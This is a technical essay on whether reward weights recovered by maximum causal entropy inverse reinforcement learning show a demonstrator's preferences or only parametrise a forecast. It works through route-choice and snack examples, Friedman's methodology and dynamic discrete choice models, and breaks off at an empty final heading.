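# Does Optimal Prediction of Behavior Justify Reading Recovered Rewards as Values?

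## The prediction problem and where the reward weights come from

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a reward function from behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action an agent can take in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the stock examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. They credit Ng and Russell (2000) with introducing the inverse approach. It learns the reward function from a demonstrator, which is a person, animal or machine that already does the task.

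The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They describe the fitted function as travelers' route preferences, meaning how people weigh traffic against distance, hills, safety and scenery. This description is natural but not obviously right.

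The reason for doubt is how the best-known method works. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call maximum causal entropy (MCE) the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced it in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and one of their main justifications was a theorem about prediction. The reward weights are multipliers on the constraints of an optimization problem. It is a separate question whether these multipliers reveal what the demonstrator prefers, let alone values. Answering it requires an exact account of where they come from.

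### States, features and losses

The setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. For a driver, the states might be intersections and the actions turns. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The process normally also includes a reward function, but in the inverse problem that function is unknown.

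A handful of demonstrations isn't enough to recover an arbitrary reward, so the modeler first chooses some features, which are measured quantities of a state or action, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·F(s, a). In one experiment in the 2010 paper, a mechanic tests or repairs one component at a time in a car that will not start. Each action has three features: its cost to the car's owner, its profit to the mechanic, and the time it takes. Ziebart and colleagues remark that a mechanic should ideally keep the owner's cost down, but that an overbooked one might save time and a less ethical one might go for profit. The example shows why it is appealing to read the weights as motives. However, the mechanic was simulated, and the researchers scored the method on how well it predicted the next repair. Even with a tenth of the training data, it predicted better than a model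 that counted past frequencies.

Log loss scores a forecaster who announces a probability for each possible action. After the demonstrator acts, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to that action. The loss is zero if that probability was one, 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if it was one half, and infinite if it was zero. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities minimizes expected log loss by announcing them, and the expected loss is then the entropy of the distribution, −Σ p log p.

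### Matching the averages

The modeler watches many episodes and records the average total of each feature per episode in a list, c. The MCE method requires the fitted policy to reproduce c in expectation. Gleave and Toyer give the usual reason. If the demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, then any policy's expected reward is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. A policy that matches the demonstrator's totals therefore has the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. The modeler can then imitate the demonstrator without knowing the weights, but this may be a problem for anyone trying to learn them.

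Matching features does not determine a single policy. Ziebart and colleagues point out that usually no strictly optimal policy produces the observed feature totals, while many random policies do. In a helicopter simulation, they generated five hovering flights of 100 time steps from an optimal controller with noise in its actions, then fitted a cost function by two methods. An earlier method, which searches for costs under which the demonstrations are optimal, did badly because no optimal trajectory for any cost function had the demonstrated features. The MCE model matched the demonstrations' average performance by construction.

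To pick one policy from the many that match, the method borrows the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957: choose the least committed distribution consistent with what you know. In a sequence of decisions, one has to be careful about whose uncertainty is at stake. A driver choosing a turn does not yet know whether the bridge ahead will be open, so a model of that choice must not condition on it. Causal entropy respects this. It adds up the uncertainty of each action given only what has happened so far:

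H(A‖S) = E[ −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

An earlier model, which Ziebart et al. applied to drivers' routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), defines entropy over whole trajectories instead. When every action has a certain outcome, the two models are equivalent, and the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They differ when outcomes depend on chance. Gleave and Toyer describe an agent who can take a long, sure path or try a shortcut that may end badly. If the trajectory model is extended to this case, it can assign a high probability to taking the shortcut and succeeding when the payoff is large, as though the agent could control its luck. In a simulated pursuit game with three players on a four-by-four grid, Ziebart and colleagues found that the causal model predicted moves consistently better than another model with this flaw.

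So the problem is:

maximize H(A‖S) over policies π

subject to E_π[ Σₜ F(sₜ, aₜ) ] = c

given the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a).

The prediction problem involves an entropy, some averages and a known environment, but no reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) keeps the same order of operations when it extends the method to very large populations of agents. The policy comes from the entropy criterion, and the reward arises only implicitly, through the feature-matching constraint.

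### The weights as multipliers

The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn each constraint into a penalty with an adjustable price. That gives the Lagrangian

Λ(π, θ) = H(A‖S) + θ·( E_π[ Σₜ F(sₜ, aₜ) ] − c )

with one number in θ for each feature. These numbers are the dual variables, and they are the reward weights. For the moment they are only prices on a mismatch between predicted and observed averages.

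Now hold θ fixed and look for the best policy. The term θ·c is a constant, so what remains to maximize is the expected sum of θ·F(s, a) plus the entropy. That is the problem of an agent who collects a reward of θ·F(s, a) at each step and a bonus for acting unpredictably. Its solution comes from a recursion that starts at the last step and runs backward, the soft Bellman equations:

Qₜ(s, a) = θ·F(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′), summing over next states s′

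Vₜ(s) = log Σ exp Qₜ(s, a), summing over actions a

πₜ(a | s) = exp( Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s) )

V is zero after the last step. Qₜ is the long-run worth of an action, Vₜ is that of a state, and the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its worth. Potential shaping, which adds the expected change in some function of the state to the reward, leaves this policy unchanged. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives Richard Bellman's equation from the 1950s for an agent who maximizes expected reward. Rawat and Rust show that econometric models of dynamic choice lead to the same equations from different assumptions.

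θ is called the reward weights because of this resemblance. Gleave and Toyer write that it leaves them "(somewhat) justified" in interpreting θ this way. Ziebart and colleagues were more cautious in 2010, writing that the utilities in their diagrams should count as "potentials for inferring a probability distribution over decisions."

The method chooses the θ that minimizes g(θ), the maximum value of the Lagrangian at a given θ. The gradient of g is the predicted feature totals minus the observed ones, so each descent step moves θ in the direction of observed minus predicted. If the model predicts less highway driving than the demonstrator did, the step raises the weight on highway. The algorithm alternates between solving the soft Bellman equations and taking such a step, and it stops when the predicted and observed averages agree.

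For the θ found this way to solve the original problem, the maximization and its dual must have the same value. Gleave and Toyer warn that the problem is not convex in general when written in terms of the step-by-step policy. Ziebart and colleagues instead use the probabilities of action sequences as their variables, with each action conditioned only on the past. In those variables, the constraints are linear and the entropy is concave. Duality then holds if some policy achieves the observed averages and the solution gives every action a positive probability.

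A short calculation ties these pieces together. By the third equation, the loss on a single action is Vₜ(sₜ) − Qₜ(sₜ, aₜ). Substitute the first equation for Qₜ, add up over an episode and take expectations, and the intermediate values of V cancel. For any behavior at all that takes place in the known environment and has feature averages c,

expected log loss of the policy with weights θ = E[ V₁(s₁) ] − θ·c

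and the right-hand side is exactly g(θ). So the θ that solves the dual is also the θ that minimizes log loss on the demonstrations. To minimize log loss is to maximize likelihood, which means that a statistician who had never heard of causal entropy, and simply fitted the soft-optimal policy to the data by maximum likelihood, would get the same weights. Gleave and Toyer derive this equivalence for finite horizons. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, prove it for an infinite horizon with discounting. It depends on the reward being linear in the features. Many current systems use a neural network instead, and for them maximum likelihood still makes sense while the argument from feature matching lapses, although Gleave and Toyer report that such models seem to work well in practice.

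### What the theorem guarantees

The forecasting theorem is about a game with two players. A forecaster moves first and commits to a rule q, which gives a probability for each next action in light of the states and actions so far. An adversary then chooses how the demonstrator really behaves. The adversary may pick any behavior p, however strange, that produces the feature averages c in the known environment. Changing the transition probabilities is not allowed, and neither is letting actions depend on states that lie in the future. The forecaster wants a small total log loss and the adversary a large one. The theorem of Ziebart and colleagues is that the MCE policy attains

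min over q, max over p, of E_p[ −Σₜ log q(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

The formula in the 2010 paper lacks the minus sign. This is plainly a slip, because taken literally the formula would have the forecaster aim to be wrong. The same three researchers include the sign when they return to the result in *Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011).

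The proof follows one for single outcomes in Grünwald and Dawid's *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory* (2004). The calculation above shows that, at the fitted θ, the MCE policy has the same expected loss against every behavior the adversary may choose, and that this loss equals the maximum causal entropy. If the forecaster announces anything else, the adversary can choose the MCE policy as the demonstrator's behavior. The forecast then differs from the true probabilities, so its expected loss is higher than theirs, and therefore no other forecast has a smaller worst-case expected loss.

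Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should maximize entropy, and they note that minimax reasoning has its own problems. Someone with good grounds to think the demonstrator is not the worst case can often forecast better.

The assumptions also affect what θ can mean. The forecaster must know the environment, and it must be the one in which the demonstrator acted. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the proof that a solution exists relies on this match. If the two environments differ, there may be no policy that reproduces the observed averages. The averages must also be exact, but real ones come from a finite sample. The usual remedy lets the model miss them by a small margin, which amounts to a penalty on large weights, so in practice θ also depends on how much error the modeler allows.

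The policy and the reward weights also depend on the choice of log loss. Lee, Choi and Oh proved that under the Brier score, which penalizes squared errors in the probabilities, the robust policy maximizes a different entropy and can give some actions a probability of exactly zero. Mai, Chan and Jaillet (2019), in *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, change the entropy to account for overlapping paths. If three paths have equal rewards, the standard model gives each a probability of one third, even when two of them share almost their whole length and a sensible observer would expect something nearer to a half for the separate path and a quarter for each of the other two. Their generalized entropy can correct for the overlap, and it has a worst-case guarantee for a correspondingly altered loss. In both cases there is still a guarantee, but it applies to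 a different policy, and the fitted weights change too.

### Three routes to work

For example, a traveler chooses each morning among three routes to work, which contain 0, 1 and 2 stretches of highway. The modeler records a single feature, the number of highway stretches, which averages 1.5 per trip.

With one step and no chance events, the soft Bellman equations reduce to probabilities proportional to 1, x and x², where x is the exponential of θ. Matching the average requires

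(x + 2x²) / (1 + x + x²) = 1.5

or x² − x − 3 = 0. The positive solution is x = 2.303, so the weight is θ = 0.834 and the forecast is about (0.116, 0.268, 0.616). The gradient method gets there too. At θ = 0 the forecast is a third for each route, the predicted average is 1, and the shortfall of 0.5 pushes the weight up. A step of that size brings the predicted average to 1.32, the next one to 1.42, and the weight creeps toward 0.834.

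The adversary has little room in this game. If the traveler takes the route without highway on a fraction t of mornings, the average of 1.5 forces the other two fractions to be 0.5 − 2t and 0.5 + t, so t lies between 0 and a quarter. The two extreme cases are a traveler who never takes that route and splits evenly between the others, (0, 0.5, 0.5), and one who takes it every fourth morning and never uses the middle route, (0.25, 0, 0.75). Expected losses, in nats, for several forecasts:

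| Forecast | Traveler (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Traveler (0.25, 0, 0.75) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE: (0.116, 0.268, 0.616) | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.901 |
| Equal thirds | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| (0.05, 0.40, 0.55) | 0.757 | 1.197 | 1.197 |
| (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

The MCE forecast has a loss of 0.901 against each traveler, and no other forecast has a worst-case loss that low. Two of the other forecasts have a lower loss than MCE against the first traveler but a higher loss against the second.

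Both travelers also get the same weight. One never takes the route without highway, while the other takes it one morning in four and never takes the middle route. The method returns 0.834 for each because it uses only the average number of highway stretches. It therefore wrongly predicts that the second traveler will take the middle route on more than a quarter of mornings. A modeler who noticed this could add a feature and refit, but the weights would then change. The full-support condition matters here too, because if the traveler had always taken the route with two stretches, the average would be 2 and no finite weight could reproduce it. The weight also depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the same observations lead to the forecast (0.083, 0.333, 0.583), with a multiplier of 0.5.

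The weight of 0.834 has two definite meanings, both about the forecast. Each additional stretch of highway multiplies a route's forecast odds by 2.303, the exponential of the weight. The weight is also the Lagrange multiplier on a constraint, so it gives the rate at which the worst-case loss changes with the data. If the observed average had been 1.51 instead of 1.50, that loss would have been about 0.008 nats lower.

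The mathematics does not require the multipliers to belong to anyone with preferences. *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2013) presents the principle as a general way to estimate an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. *Discriminative System Identification via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Chen and Ziebart, 2013) reverses the roles, taking the controller's policy as known and estimating the system it steers. This also produces multipliers and a soft recursion that closely resembles Bellman's, but it would be odd to read those multipliers as a machine part's preferences. Reading a commuter's multipliers as preferences seems far less odd, and perhaps it is right. Still, 0.834 is the solution to a forecasting problem, and it remains an open question what, if anything, it shows about the traveler.

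## The view that the weights are only parameters of a forecast

On the forecast reading, the traveler's weight of 0.834 is a parameter in a prediction rule, like the constants in a formula for the tides. Those constants have to be right for the formula to predict well, but no one takes them as evidence that the sea has preferences. Someone who holds this view can accept all the mathematics and use the model every day without concluding that the traveler likes highways.

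### Demonstrators without motives

The worst-case guarantee covers every behavior with the observed feature averages, and its proof doesn't require the behavior to come from a preference. The two travelers who average 1.5 stretches of highway, for example, might have no attitude to highway stretches as such. The one who chooses (0.25, 0, 0.75) might drive his mother to a clinic along local roads every fourth morning and go straight to work on the other three. The one who chooses (0, 0.5, 0.5) might toss a coin between the first two routes her phone lists. Both would still get a weight of 0.834, and the forecast's expected log loss would be 0.901 nats for each.

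Grünwald and Dawid call a forecast with this property an equalizer rule. The earlier formula for the expected loss, E[ V₁(s₁) ] − θ·c, gives 2.152 − 0.834 × 1.5 = 0.901 here. The only fact about the traveler it uses is the average of 1.5 stretches.

This is a problem for anyone who cites the model's score as evidence about motives. A traveler who really did choose by the soft-optimal rule, with a true weight of 0.834, would also produce a loss of 0.901, the same as the coin tosser and the dutiful son. Other comparisons would distinguish the three. For example, a forecaster who knew the actual frequencies would have a loss of only 0.693 nats for the coin tosser and 0.562 for the son. But that is a reason to look for a better forecast, which would have its own multipliers.

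Gleave and Toyer describe θ in two ways. In the derivation, it is a set of "penalty weights" that enforce the match between predicted and observed averages. In their introduction, the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing, which lets the model treat imperfect actions as random mistakes. The first description is true of any demonstrator, while the second applies to only one kind. It is false of the son, who makes no mistakes when he drives to the clinic.

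*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) extends the same duality from matching a few feature averages to matching the demonstrator's whole occupancy measure, meaning how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. The recovered costs are the dual variables of these matching constraints, one for each pair of state and action. The paper recasts inverse reinforcement learning as a way to induce a policy with the right occupancy measure. As Mai and colleagues point out, the paper's own algorithm imitates the demonstrator without recovering a reward function. If the policy can be learned without recovering the reward, it is harder to regard the reward as what the method was meant to discover.

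Reading the weights as values raises a further problem when several people interact. *Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) extends the maximum entropy approach to games, such as drivers choosing among shared roads. Waugh and colleagues assume that the players share one utility function, linear in features such as travel time and distance. Their forecast is the most random joint behavior in which the players have no more regret than in the observed play, under any utility function of that form. Regret is what a player could gain by a deviation, such as taking the tunnel whenever the traffic signal recommends the bridge. They remark that the dual multipliers can be read as utility vectors, but the solution contains a separate vector for each deviation. Unless these vectors agree, they cannot all be the one utility function that the players are assumed to share.

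In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues called the utilities in their diagrams "potentials", a more neutral word. In statistics, a potential is a score that makes some configurations more probable than others. Statistical models of images use potentials to make neighboring pixels tend to match, which doesn't imply that pixels have preferences. The word is good evidence of how the inventors understood the mathematics, but they did not keep to this neutral language. On the next page, they say that modeling several agents matters for uncovering the motives of negotiating parties, and they set out to recover the agents' utilities.

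### The weights depend on the score

Suppose a child repeatedly picks one of three snack bags. One holds a chocolate, one an apple, and one is empty, and the child picks them with frequencies 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The modeler records the number of chocolates and the number of apples as features, so the bags have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The averages are 0.7 chocolates and 0.2 apples per choice. With only three bags, these averages determine all three probabilities, so any method that matches them must forecast 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

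Under log loss, forecast odds are exponentials of differences in reward. The chocolate is seven times as likely as the empty bag, so its weight is log 7, or 1.95. The apple is twice as likely as the empty bag, so its weight is log 2, or 0.69. The ratio of these weights makes a chocolate worth 2.8 apples.

If the modeler scores forecasts by the Brier score instead, the entropy changes too. Lee, Choi and Oh's *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning* identifies the entropy that goes with this score as the Tsallis entropy, which in their version is half the expected value of 1 − π(a | s). The resulting policy sets the probability of each action to its long-run worth minus a threshold common to all the actions, or to zero if the difference is negative, with no exponentials. The weights are therefore differences between probabilities, 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the chocolate and 0.2 − 0.1 =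 0.1 for the apple, so a chocolate is now worth six apples.

In the three-routes example, changing the score changed both the forecast and the weight. Here the forecasts are identical, so more data on choices among these bags could not favor one set of weights over the other. Changing units does not help either, because multiplying the entropy by a constant multiplies both weights by that constant and leaves their ratio unchanged.

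In *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020) give a formula, covering a wide class of entropies, for a reward that makes a given policy the unique optimum. With the usual Shannon entropy, the reward of an action is the logarithm of its probability. With the Tsallis entropy, it is the probability itself, up to a term that is the same for every action in that state. In one of their experiments, a simulated player chose among four levers with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Under the Shannon entropy, the reward rises by 0.69 from the first lever to the second but by only 0.29 from the third to the fourth. Under the Tsallis entropy, it rises by the same amount each time. Their algorithm learned what they call the ground truth rewards. But they compute this ground truth from the player's policy and the chosen entropy, so the same player has a different ground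 truth under each entropy.

The formula applies to anything with stable frequencies. It gives a spinner with sectors of 70, 20 and 10 percent, labeled with the contents of the three bags, exactly the same weights as the child.

Which score to use depends on the modeler's purpose. Grünwald and Dawid give data compression and Kelly gambling as cases where log loss is clearly appropriate. In compression, the forecaster gives short codes to likely events and the loss is the length of the message, so 0.901 nats is 1.30 bits per trip. In Kelly gambling, the bettor divides a stake among the outcomes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. For other decisions, they define a different entropy for each loss. It would be strange if a child's taste for chocolate depended on what the observer used the forecast for.

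Bashiri, Ziebart and Zhang, in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, use a general version of the forecasting game, of which maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case with log loss. Their formulation makes it easier to see that the weights are multipliers on the feature constraints, which restrict the adversary. In general the game has two solutions, a policy for the learner with the smallest worst-case loss and a policy for the adversary with the largest generalized entropy. To get from the weights to a reward, Bashiri and colleagues also assume that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features. This is reasonable in many applications, but it doesn't follow from the game.

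How damaging is all this to someone who believes that the child has real preferences and that the weights estimate them? Less than it may seem. Both scores rank the chocolate above the apple and the apple above nothing. The two models are also different hypotheses about how the child chooses, and they make different predictions as soon as the choice changes. Add a fourth bag with three apples in it:

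| | Chocolate | One apple | Empty | Three apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, log loss | 1.95 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Forecast, log loss | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Reward, Brier score | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Forecast, Brier score | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The first model gives the three apples the highest probability, and the second gives them half the probability of the chocolate. A few dozen choices would probably show which model is closer. Someone who reads the weights as preferences can therefore reply that picking an entropy is a guess about how people choose, and that evidence can correct it. This seems right, but then the support for the weights comes from that evidence. The minimax theorem adds no support, because an equally good theorem holds for the other score.

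### What the 2010 experiments measured

Two experiments in the 2010 paper could have tested whether the method recovers utilities, because the demonstrators were simulations whose exact utilities Ziebart and colleagues knew.

Each of the three players in the pursuit game had a mobility, the chance that an attempted move succeeds, between 0.2 and 1. Each also had a utility between −1 and 1 for sharing a square with each of the others. The researchers drew these numbers at random and computed optimal policies for a range of planning horizons. To generate each move, they picked a horizon at random and then an action from that horizon's policy. For each of six settings, they produced five 40-step sequences for training and one for testing. In some of the more elaborate play, an evader helped its pursuer corner a second evader whom the pursuer liked better, so that it would be left alone.

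The researchers simulated the mechanic's choices by taking the long-run worth of each test or repair under a fixed set of feature weights, adding Gaussian noise, and selecting the action with the highest total. Noise with an extreme value distribution would have produced the soft-optimal form exactly, as Rawat and Rust explain, but Gaussian noise does not. The fitted model's error rate soon fell to the limit set by the mechanic's own randomness.

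The experiments measured perplexity, which is a function of log loss, and for the mechanic also the error rate. The paper doesn't compare the fitted utilities with the true ones, although the true ones were available. The fitted utilities may have been close, but both experiments showed success only at forecasting. Neither demonstrator chose by the model's rule. One had a changing planning horizon, and the other had noise of a kind the model doesn't assume. The model still predicted both well, as one would expect if accurate forecasts don't require a true account of how the demonstrator decides.

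Waugh and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the 2010 paper, state this order of priorities explicitly. They say that econometricians are interested in the intentions behind behavior, while for the machine learning community the predictive performance of the learned model is "most pivotal". They also describe behavior as "the only observable quantity".

### Leaves and billiard players

Economists had been arguing about a similar question for decades. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, defended theories that assume firms maximize their returns, although no businessman solves the textbook equations. A Cambridge collection about the essay, which shares its title, calls it the most cited and most controversial methodological writing in twentieth-century economics.

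Friedman thinks we should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. He suggests the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one deliberately sought as much sunlight as it could get, given its neighbors. This correctly implies that leaves are usually denser on the south side of a tree, and less so, or not at all, when something shades that side. Leaves don't seek anything, but Friedman thinks this is no objection because the hypothesis is only about where they are. Likewise, an expert billiard player shoots as if he knew the formulas for the best directions of travel, though he may say that he just figures it out.

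On this argument, the commuter chooses routes as if each stretch of highway were worth 0.834 to him, and nobody needs more than the "as if." Friedman also explains why such talk is useful even when nobody believes it literally. One could replace the hypothesis about leaves with a list of rules for how dense they are in each setting, such as a level field or a northern slope in the middle of a forest, but "leaves seek sunlight" is a shorter way of giving the whole list. Waugh and colleagues make a similar case for utility functions, arguing that goals often compactly encode a strategy that would otherwise take a very large number of observations to learn. The mechanic model's good results with a tenth of the data fit this explanation well. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent reason to write down a reward function without thinking that it describes what anyone values.

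But the essay supports the forecast reading less than it might appear to. Friedman grants that infinitely many hypotheses always fit a finite body of evidence, and that we choose among them partly for their simplicity and fruitfulness. He also prefers a different account of the leaves, on which sunlight makes them grow, because it belongs to a more general theory that has survived more tests. And he has an independent reason to expect the "as if" to work for experts and firms: a player who could not match the formulas would not be an expert, and a firm that strayed far from maximum returns would tend to lose its resources. That reason does not extend to commuters, because no comparable process takes them off the road for failing to maximize 0.834 per stretch.

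Friedman's most useful example for the present question concerns antitrust law. Suppose the assumption that firms seek returns by any means, including monopoly, correctly predicts when an industry will adopt basing-point pricing, a system in which sellers quote delivered prices as though all goods shipped from the same few places. A prosecutor wants to know whether the firms conspired. Friedman says the assumption's predictive success does not establish that they did. Evidence of a conspiracy would be things like letters and memorandums. He allows that success in one task should raise our confidence about the other, by an amount that depends on how closely related the two are, but he thinks this amount is hard to state.

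Predicting a commuter's turns and finding out what he cares about are different tasks. But by Friedman's own standard, a good forecast is some evidence about the commuter's preferences, so his essay doesn't support the claim that it is no evidence at all. How strong the evidence is depends on how the commuter's choices relate to what he cares about, which log loss doesn't measure.

### A helicopter flown on the fitted cost

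The 2010 paper also contains the best reply to the forecast reading. In the helicopter experiment, besides predicting the noisy demonstrations, Ziebart and colleagues computed the optimal controller for the fitted cost function and used it to fly the simulated helicopter. They then scored the flights by the original cost function, which had generated the demonstrations and which the learner had no access to. The controller did at least as well as the demonstrator, and often better.

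The new controller's success would be surprising if the weights were useful only for forecasting. The controller does what the noisy demonstrator was trying to do, but without the noise, so it is not a forecast of the demonstrator's behavior. Its success also depended on which cost was fitted, since the controller built on the rival method's cost performed poorly.

The paper attributes the improvement to the cost being quadratic, rather than to the method having found the true cost. For a helicopter with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, the MCE policy is the optimal controller for the fitted cost plus random variation in the actions. Removing that variation leaves the average flight path unchanged and reduces the scatter around it, both in the helicopter's state and in the controls. Any cost that adds up squared deviations, with no negative weights, then falls or stays the same. The true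 cost was of this kind, and the MCE policy had already matched the demonstrator's performance on it. The improvement would therefore have appeared even if the fitted weights had differed noticeably from the true ones.

The experiment shows that the fitted cost can guide action in the simulator where the demonstrations took place, for a demonstrator built to minimize a cost of the assumed form. That is more than forecasting alone guarantees. But the experiment does not measure how close the weights came to the true ones, and the guarantee does not carry over to rewards in general. In the commuter example, the route that maximizes the fitted reward is always the one with two stretches of highway. That is good advice for someone who likes highways, but the son who drives his mother to the clinic would never get there by following it, even though the forecast of his routes would have the same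 worst-case guarantee as before.

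## The view that the weights estimate preferences

The structural reading takes the reward weights as estimates of what the demonstrator actually prefers, given assumptions about what he believes, how much he cares about the future and what the observer cannot see. An economist would say that the son who drives his mother to the clinic likes the highway, but on some mornings has a reason to avoid it that nobody recorded. The equations are the same as in the MCE model, but under this reading the son makes no mistakes and chooses nothing at random.

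Economists have a practical reason to estimate preferences as well as forecast behavior. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate the effects of different taxes. They calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on gasoline would together make most Danes better off, raise revenue, and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that people would be better off makes no sense if the weights are only constants in a forecast.

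### Choosing the best action every time

Someone who maximizes expected reward has one best action in each state, ties aside, and always takes it. But people in the same recorded situation do different things, and if a model assumes they always take the best action, a single departure makes the likelihood of the data zero. Dynamic discrete choice models avoid this problem by assuming that the observer sees only part of the situation. Daniel McFadden developed the approach for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987.

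In Rust's model, the reward for action a in state s is θ·F(s, a) + ε(a). The extra term ε(a) is a taste shock, which the person knows when choosing and the observer never learns. It might stand for an errand or a bad night's sleep. The person gets new shocks at every step. They do not depend on earlier shocks, and they affect the next state only through the action. Finally, each shock independently follows the type 1 extreme value distribution, or Gumbel distribution:

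P( ε(a) ≤ x ) = exp( −exp( −(x + 0.577) ) )

The constant 0.577 makes the average shock zero. Let β be the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later, and let V(s′) be the total that the person can expect from state s′ onward before learning the shocks there. Leaving its shock aside, an action is then worth

Q(s, a) = θ·F(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

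and the person takes whichever action has the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). To find V, we need to know how high the best of these totals tends to be. The best total is below x only if all of them are, so we multiply their probabilities:

Π exp( −exp( −(x + 0.577 − Q(s, a)) ) ) = exp( −exp( −(x + 0.577) ) · Σ exp Q(s, a) )

The right-hand side is the same Gumbel distribution, moved to the right by log Σ exp Q(s, a). Its average was zero before the move, so

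V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over actions a

The probability that action a comes out on top takes one more integral, over the chance that every other action falls short of it. The result is

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

These are the soft Bellman equations with a discount factor added. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) presents this derivation alongside the one for an agent who gets a bonus for entropy. If the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, and the entropy bonus has a weight of one, the same reward and discount factor lead to the same policy in both models, and therefore to the same distribution over everything an observer records.

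For the traveler with a weight of 0.834, the three routes are worth 0, 0.834 and 1.668 before shocks. Suppose one morning the shocks are 2.1, −0.3 and 0.2. The totals are then 2.1, 0.534 and 1.868, so the route without highway is his best choice, and he takes it. Over many mornings he takes the three routes with frequencies of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616, as in the MCE forecast.

The structural reading is a stronger claim than the minimax theorem, so it can be wrong in more ways. The theorem needs only the son's average of 1.5 stretches, but the shock model also implies that he takes the middle route on 26.8 percent of mornings. If he goes twenty mornings without taking it, which has probability 0.002 under the model, a sensible modeler would drop the model or add a feature for clinic days. The distribution assumed for the shocks is also open to doubt. Rawat and Rust call the extreme value assumption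 restrictive and explain that it greatly reduces computation.

### What the entropy term stands for

The average shock is zero, but the average shock of the chosen action is not, because people choose actions partly for their shocks. Under the extreme value assumption, the expected shock of an action, given that the person chose it, is −log π(a | s). The traveler's rarest choice therefore has the strongest unseen reasons behind it. They are worth 2.15 on average when he takes the route without highway, but only 0.48 when he takes the one with two stretches. Averaged over all his mornings, the unseen reward is

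−Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s) = 0.901

This is the entropy of his policy, and it equals the forecaster's worst-case loss of 0.901 from earlier. Rawat and Rust point out that in economics the entropy term is the expected value of the part of the reward that the person receives but the observer cannot see. In inverse reinforcement learning, they write, the term expresses a direct preference for randomizing. They find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own policy. One can also treat the entropy purely as a modeling device, as in the forecasting derivation, in which case the scatter in the traveler's choices could be plain error.

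These accounts agree about everything the traveler does, but not about what is good for him. Suppose that someone else starts to pick his route. His expected reward per trip, including any unseen reward or any pleasure in randomness, would be:

| Who picks the route | He has unseen reasons | He likes randomness | He makes random mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveler | 2.15 | 2.15 | 1.25 |
| A die weighted to his usual odds | 1.25 | 2.15 | 1.25 |
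| An app that always picks two stretches | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The app improves his trips by 0.42 if his detours are mistakes, but makes them worse by 0.48 if he has reasons for them. The die would be harmless to someone who likes randomness, but it would send the son along the highway on clinic days. No record of his past trips can distinguish these cases because, as Kang notes, the shock and entropy models are statistically indistinguishable from such data.

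In a fourth account, which Rawat and Rust cite, Matějka and McKay (2015) derive softmax choice by assuming that a person gives up some utility to learn about the options, with entropy measuring how much. Their model covers a single decision, and extending it to sequences would require keeping track of what the person has learned so far.

For commuters, unobserved reasons seem much more plausible than a preference for choosing at random. This supports the structural reading, but the support comes from what we know about commuters, since the equations are equally compatible with the other accounts.

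### One reward for every destination

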